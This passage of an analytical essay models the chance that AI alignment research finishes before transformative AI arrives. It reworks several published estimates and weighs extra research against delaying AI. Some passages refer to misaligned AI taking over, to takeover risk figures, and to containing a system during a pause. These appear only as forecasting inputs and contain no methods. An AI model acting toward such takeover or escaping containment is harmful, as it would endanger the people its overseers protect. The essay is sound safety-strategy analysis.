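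The starting figure of 9.8% also depends on how we summarise the survey. The headline result of Bates's earlier essay was only 1.6% because it used the geometric mean of the odds. An ordinary average gives 9.65%, according to a commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, who argued that someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49% should bet as if it were 25%. The choice of average changes the estimated risk sixfold, while adding competitors to the race changes it by a third.

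Bates acknowledges other limits of the model. The model assumes that alignment happens in one step and reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero, which Bates thinks may be too strict. It treats time as the constraint on alignment, when the real constraint may be money or expertise. It cannot represent governments responding to danger by funding more research. Bates also describes the model's structure as "extremely inelegant", and some of the survey questions were ambiguous.

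Replacing solution dates with D and C(t) would let the model account for money and expertise, because extra funding would then change C(t). The model can currently show only the effect of time. When Bates moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, or fell by about a tenth of a percentage point per year of delay. Bates did not trust the model enough to rely on the per-year figure.

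### From a percentage done to a probability

Unlike the other two, Dearnaley's March 2026 calculation includes research effort. He guesses that alignment is 10% done, or 20% if the detailed work that AI might soon help with is excluded. If research effort grew 20% a year for five years, alignment would be 25% to 50% done. If growth rose immediately to 50% a year, it would be 40% to 80% done.

Dearnaley considers the faster growth possible because applications to training programmes are rising quickly. Applications to one programme, MATS, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. This shows that many people want to enter the field, but it is weaker evidence of how many will find jobs. Dearnaley himself thinks the limit is funding.

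In the threshold model, a problem that is 25% done is still unsolved, so the 25% is not the chance of success. Success is possible only if D is smaller than we think.

We can make this precise without using researcher-years at all. Let f be the fraction of the work that is done today, C(0)/D. The field finishes by time t if total effort grows by a factor of at least 1/f, so that

f ≥ C(0)/C(t)

It no longer matters whether past effort was 3,600 or 27,000 researcher-years, as long as our belief about f stays the same. The table shows how much of the work must already be done for the field to finish by each arrival date in the base example.

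| Arrival of transformative AI | Needed today, with 20% growth | Needed today, with growth rising to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 69% | 64% |
| 5 years | 40% | 25% |
| 10 years | 16% | 4% |
| 20 years | 3% | under 0.1% |

With a five-year deadline and 20% growth, the chance of finishing is therefore the chance that alignment is already at least 40% done. Dearnaley is "rather certain" that less than 40% is done. If we take this to mean 95% certain, his probability of finishing in five years is 5%, and he didn't need to choose a distribution to calculate it.

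For the other dates we do need one. To get from his inputs to a value of P, we make five assumptions:

1. His 10% is a median, so before conditioning there is an even chance that D is above or below 100,000 researcher-years.
2. D is lognormal. Being 95% certain that the work is less than 40% done then gives a log standard deviation of ln 4/1.645, or 0.84.
3. The field's total effort keeps growing by 20% a year.
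4. Transformative AI arrives at one of the base example's four dates, with the same probabilities.
5. Alignment has a solution, and its difficulty tells us nothing about when AI will arrive.

The resulting P is 23%. The base example, whose spread is about twice as wide, gives 25%. The two are close because Dearnaley's narrower spread lowers the chances at the early dates, such as from 13% to 5% at five years, but raises the chance at the 20-year date from 75% to 94%.

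Assumption 4 is ours, and he might not accept it. He hopes that AGI is at least five years away, with superintelligence coming either quickly or slowly after that. If we remove the two-year date and rescale the others, P rises to 32%.

Assumption 1 may be optimistic. Dearnaley quotes the old joke that the first 80% of a job takes 80% of the time and the remaining 20% takes another 80%. If that were literally true, the whole job would take 1.6 times as long as early progress suggests. The median of D would then be 160,000 researcher-years, and P in the base example would fall from 25% to 20%.

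The next table does the same for all four of his scenarios, using the base example's wider spread. The median D is 100,000 if the work is 10% done today and 50,000 if it is 20% done.

| Done today | Annual growth | Done in five years | Chance of finishing within five years | P over all four dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 23% | 40% |
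| 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% | 47% |

The percentage done does not rank the scenarios correctly by their chance of success. A field that will be 40% done in five years has a slightly higher chance of finishing by then than one that will be 50% done. This is because the calculation conditions on past work not having succeeded, so only new work can bring success. Total effort grows fourfold in the 40% case but only two and a half times in the 50% case.

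Even when the field is 80% done, its chance of finishing is still only 32%. The field would have to pass its original median estimate to have an even chance of finishing, because conditioning has raised the median.

The rows that start at 20% also overstate the field's chances, because they leave out the detailed work, which someone still has to do before the deadline. Dearnaley expects AI to help with it, but only under supervision. If this supervised work takes exactly one year after people finish the conceptual part, P with 20% growth falls from 32% to 28%. If it takes exactly two years, P falls to 24%, so the more hopeful starting point is no better than the base example.

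### What the three models include

The last row of the table shows each result after one of the repairs above.

| | Apart | Bates | Dearnaley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Weak AGI | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | Five years from now |
| Uncertainty about the deadline | Yes, from Metaculus | Yes, from the survey | No |
| Uncertainty about when the work will be finished | Yes, a bell curve of dates | Yes, from the survey | Only a range of 10% to 20% done |
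| Research effort and its growth | No | No | Yes |
| Link between the solution date and the deadline | No | No, because of separate draws | No |
| Chance that alignment is impossible | No | Yes, from blank answers | No |
| Unrelated disasters | No | Yes | No |
| Research done by AI | No | No | Partly, in the 20% figure |
| Published result | 58.73% chance that alignment comes first | Risk falls from 9.8% to 6.7% | 25% to 50% done |
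| Reworked result | 13% with a 2028 deadline and past dates removed | Risk falls to about 7.8% with each person's answers kept together | 13% to 20% chance of finishing within five years |

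## What the result can be used for

Whether to become an alignment researcher or support slowing down AI depends on how much each action would change P, so the 25% from the base example isn't enough to decide. To estimate the change, we run the calculation with and without the action, changing only the input that the action affects. An error in the other inputs often shifts both results in the same direction, so the difference can be informative even when we don't trust either result.

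### One more researcher-year

Suppose transformative AI arrives in five years. The field will have done 24,883 researcher-years of work by then, and one more would make it 24,884. That extra year changes the outcome only if D lies between those two numbers. The chance of this is f_D(24,883), where f_D is the probability density of D after conditioning. We don't know the arrival date, so we average over all of them:

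Gain per researcher-year = ∫ f_D(C(t)) f_T(t) dt

In the base example, one extra researcher-year now would raise P, the probability that enough alignment research is done before transformative AI arrives, by about six in a million. An extra 1,000 researcher-years now, more than half of what the field produces in a year, would raise P by about 0.6 percentage points. This assumes that people finish the extra work within two years and that it doesn't affect how fast the field grows afterwards.

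Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project essay has simpler formulas for the chance that the next unit of work solves a problem. If z is the effort spent so far, the chance is α/z for a Pareto distribution and 1/(z ln(y/z)) for a log-uniform distribution with upper bound y. With 10,000 researcher-years spent and the parameters we used earlier, the chance is about one in 33,000 for the Pareto and one in 46,000 for the log-uniform. Both are several times higher than six in a million, even though the distributions of D are not very different.

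The gap arises because the simple formulas also count successes the field would have reached before AI arrived without the extra work. To count only the successes that depend on the extra work, we evaluate the density at C(T) instead of at today's effort. For the log-uniform distribution and a five-year deadline, the gain is 1/(C(5) ln(y/z)), or one in 115,000. The z in the logarithm stays the same because it reflects what we have learned from failure so far.

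Cotton-Barratt handles the same issue in a follow-up essay by asking how much sooner extra research would bring the solution. An earlier solution to alignment helps only if it would otherwise have come too late, whereas every year gained on fusion power is worth something. In the base example, 1,000 extra researcher-years bring the solution forward by nearly five months if the field would otherwise have finished in two years, but by only five days if it would have finished in 20 years, because by then the field does that much work in less than a week.

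### One more year

The other way to raise P is to make transformative AI arrive later. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported on a proposal by six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, to slow the development of superintelligence. Larsen wanted it to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

The table compares 1,000 extra researcher-years with a one-year delay during which research continues as usual. All gains are in percentage points.

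| Arrival time | Gain from 1,000 researcher-years | Contribution to P | Gain from a one-year delay | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.94 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 0.73 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 0.38 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The delay adds about 3.4 points in total, spread across all four dates, while 83% of the benefit of the extra work comes from the two early dates.

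A year of delay adds more work the larger the field has become, whereas 1,000 researcher-years is a fixed amount. The delay adds 2,900 researcher-years if AI was due in two years and 77,000 if it was due in 20. Each of those later researcher-years is less likely to be decisive, so the benefit of a year's delay is roughly the same in both cases. A short delay raises the probability that enough research is done by g × C(t) × f_D(C(t)) per year, and C × f_D(C) is the height of D's distribution on a logarithmic scale. That height changes slowly when we are very unsure about D.

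To match the effect of a one-year delay in transformative AI, the field would need about 6,000 extra researcher-years now, equal to 60% of all the alignment work people have ever done. A ten-year delay would raise the probability that enough alignment research is done in time from 25% to 62%.

These gains depend on how much work researchers do in the added time. If funding fell and the field did only half its usual work during the extra year, the delay would add 1.8 points instead of 3.4, and if research stopped, the delay would add nothing.

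The timing of a delay could matter too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because people can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In many scenarios, he therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment. If AI were due in five years and researchers could do ten times as much work as in a normal year during a one-year pause at the end, their chance of finishing would rise from 13% to 37%. An ordinary extra year would raise it to 17%. But developers would have to be able to contain the system while they study it, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

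### Does the comparison survive other assumptions?

The next table repeats both calculations for other distributions of D.

| Distribution of D | P | Gain from 1,000 researcher-years | Share of that gain from arrival within five years | Gain from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 25% | 0.6 | 83% | 3.4 |
| Pareto, median 100,000 | 31% | 0.9 | 92% | 3.7 |
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.8 | 88% | 4.0 |
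| Narrow lognormal (log standard deviation 0.5) | 19% | 0.2 | 10% | 2.9 |
| Wide lognormal, median 30,000 | 37% | 1.0 | 89% | 4.8 |
| Wide lognormal, median 1,000,000 | 6% | 0.1 | 64% | 1.1 |

The delay is worth more than the extra work in every row, including the Pareto, although P ranges from 6% to 37%. This is partly because we compared the delay with only 1,000 researcher-years. With 5,000, the delay is still worth more in the base example (3.4 points against 2.9), but the extra work is worth slightly more in the Pareto row (3.9 points against 3.7).

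The claim that extra work matters most if AI comes soon is less robust. With the narrow lognormal, 90% of the gain comes from the ten-year date, because the field has almost no chance of finishing by the earlier dates, even with the extra work.

The gain from extra work is also uncertain, by a factor of ten in this table. Cotton-Barratt argues, more optimistically, that errors in estimating difficulty matter little because difficulty enters his formula only through a logarithm. This holds for the log-uniform distribution, where raising the upper bound from 1 million to 10 million reduces both gains by only a third. But his argument assumes that the problem might be solved at around the current level of effort. He notes that the formula fails for problems that clearly can't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars. A median of 1 million researcher-years puts alignment close to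 that category.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a way to check this. It argues that for most problems worth considering, doubling the resources should solve between 1% and 100% of the problem in expectation. In the base example, doubling today's effort gives a 9% chance of success. With a median of 1,000,000, the chance is about 1%, at the bottom of the range.

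How extra work affects other people's work can matter as much as the shape of D. Suppose new researchers attract and train others, so that adding 10% to the work done so far makes the total 10% higher at every later date. The same 1,000 researcher-years then add 1.8 points, and only about half of the gain comes from the two early dates. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used his colleagues' median estimates in two models, one without this growth effect and one with only the growth effect. Work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI in the first model, but about two-thirds as valuable in the second. He thought the truth lay between the two.

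Forethought similarly suggests that people who can do research immediately have the most influence over the risk of AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in close to two years, and that funders have the most influence if it takes close to ten, because organisations need time to spend money well. In the base example, a grant that took three years to produce its 1,000 researcher-years would miss the two-year date and lose almost half its value.

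An individual also has to consider what would happen without them. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* models one researcher's career as slightly speeding up alignment research in its race with AGI. It points out that someone else would usually take the job and do it slightly worse. If the replacement would do 90% as much, the researcher adds only a tenth of a researcher-year per year.

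Safety research could also lower P. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. In the base example, 1,000 researcher-years of safety work would leave P unchanged if it also made transformative AI arrive a little over two months sooner.

### From P to risk

The 75% in the base example is the chance that alignment is unfinished when transformative AI arrives, not the chance of catastrophe. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* also gives a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover with essentially no growth in the field.

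To get from P to risk, we need the chance of catastrophe if the work is unfinished, u, and the chance if it is finished, s:

Risk = (1 − P)u + Ps

If s is zero, a one-year delay reduces the risk by 3.4 percentage points times u. That is about 0.2 points if u is 6%, but 1.7 points if u is 50%. Two people who agree about P can therefore differ by a factor of about eight on how much a delay reduces the risk.

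The value of s may be well above zero, because developers might not use a solution even if one exists. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* avoids this problem by counting alignment as solved only if the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system, is low enough that everyone pays it. With the definition of D used here, adoption needs its own probability. If there is an 80% chance that every relevant developer would adopt a finished solution, the chance of having one in use falls from 25% to 20%. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will build it without regulation.

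P also leaves out the harm done by waiting. Bostrom weighs safety progress against the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, many of whom an aligned superintelligence might have saved. He finds that the best delay for people alive today is often between a few months and a few years. Short delays are best in his analysis both when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a longer delay for the same increase in P.

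### More than one threshold

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has questioned whether "solving the alignment problem" is a clear goal. He compares it to asking whether people will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before the first launch to the Moon. The important thing is that the rocket gets there, and engineers can succeed without ever officially solving the problem. He also suggests that the outcome may be a matter of degree, for example the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes.

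Greenblatt's (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* support the idea that alignment comes in degrees, with no single point at which it is done. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if governments cooperate to allow ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody tries to reduce it. In the plans between these extremes, the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.

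We can keep the calculation despite the objection by defining D as the effort needed to bring the risk down to a stated level. Someone who would accept a 7% risk needs a smaller D than Russell, who wants AI to be about as safe as a nuclear reactor and thinks this requires making it millions of times safer. Each level of risk has its own D and P, so a value of P means little until we say which level it refers to.

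We can also include several levels at once. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% today, falls to 15% when effort reaches a first threshold D₁, and falls to 5% when it reaches a second threshold D₂. If P₁ and P₂ are the chances of reaching each one before AI arrives, then

Risk = 50% − 35% × P₁ − 10% × P₂

Suppose D₁ has the base example's distribution and D₂ is five times as large. P₁ is then 25% and P₂ is 6%, so the risk is 41%. A one-year delay lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points, and 1,000 extra researcher-years lower it by 0.2 points. The delay still reduces the risk about six times as much, but both effects are now expressed as changes in risk, which we can compare with the downsides of acting.

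With enough thresholds, the steps merge into a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, for a whole research field, every doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit if there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty and harder problems are no more valuable. At 20% growth, the alignment field doubles its total effort every 3.8 years. The smooth curve applies to alignment only if solving some of the problems helps while others remain unsolved. If a system is dangerous until every part of the solution works, a single threshold is the better model.

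### What to report along with P

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* shows the risk of presenting a single number as the main result. Its author, a first-year university student, calculated in 2026 that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to effective charities. One input was a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that there was no such thing as the 2026 forecast of AGI's arrival that the author had cited. The author could not remember where the 0.75% came from, added a correction and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Readers could find these mistakes because the author had listed the inputs and published the calculator.

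That calculation also assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. The author was less confident in this figure than in any other input, and the result is roughly proportional to it. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* states such weaknesses more openly, listing its main assumptions before any results and describing them as "very strong, and wrong."

An honest report of P should therefore define a finished solution and the deadline, then give all three inputs with their sources and dates. It should state how D and T depend on each other, show the results for several shapes of D, and identify the change that would move the answer most. Anyone using P to argue for an action should report the change in P as well, and say whether the ranking of the options holds across those shapes. A report of the base example could be as short as this:

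There is about a 25% chance that researchers will do enough alignment work before transformative AI arrives, assuming that it does arrive and that alignment has a solution. "Enough" means enough to remove most of the risk of extinction or mass suffering from early superintelligence, and "transformative AI" means AI that could take over the world if misaligned. The calculation uses illustrative inputs and treats the difficulty of alignment and the arrival date as independent. It assumes that the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and that this total grows by 20% a year. The work required has a median of 100,000 researcher-years and an 80% range from 10,000 to 1,000,000, before ruling out values the field has already passed. AI arrives in two, five, ten or 20 years, with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. Other distributions for the required work give answers from 19% to 31%.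 The answer falls to about 18% if harder problems tend to go with later arrival, and rises to about 28% if they tend to go with earlier arrival. The arrival forecast affects the answer most. It would be 2% if AI were certain to arrive in one year, and about 71% with the dates from a 2026 expert survey.
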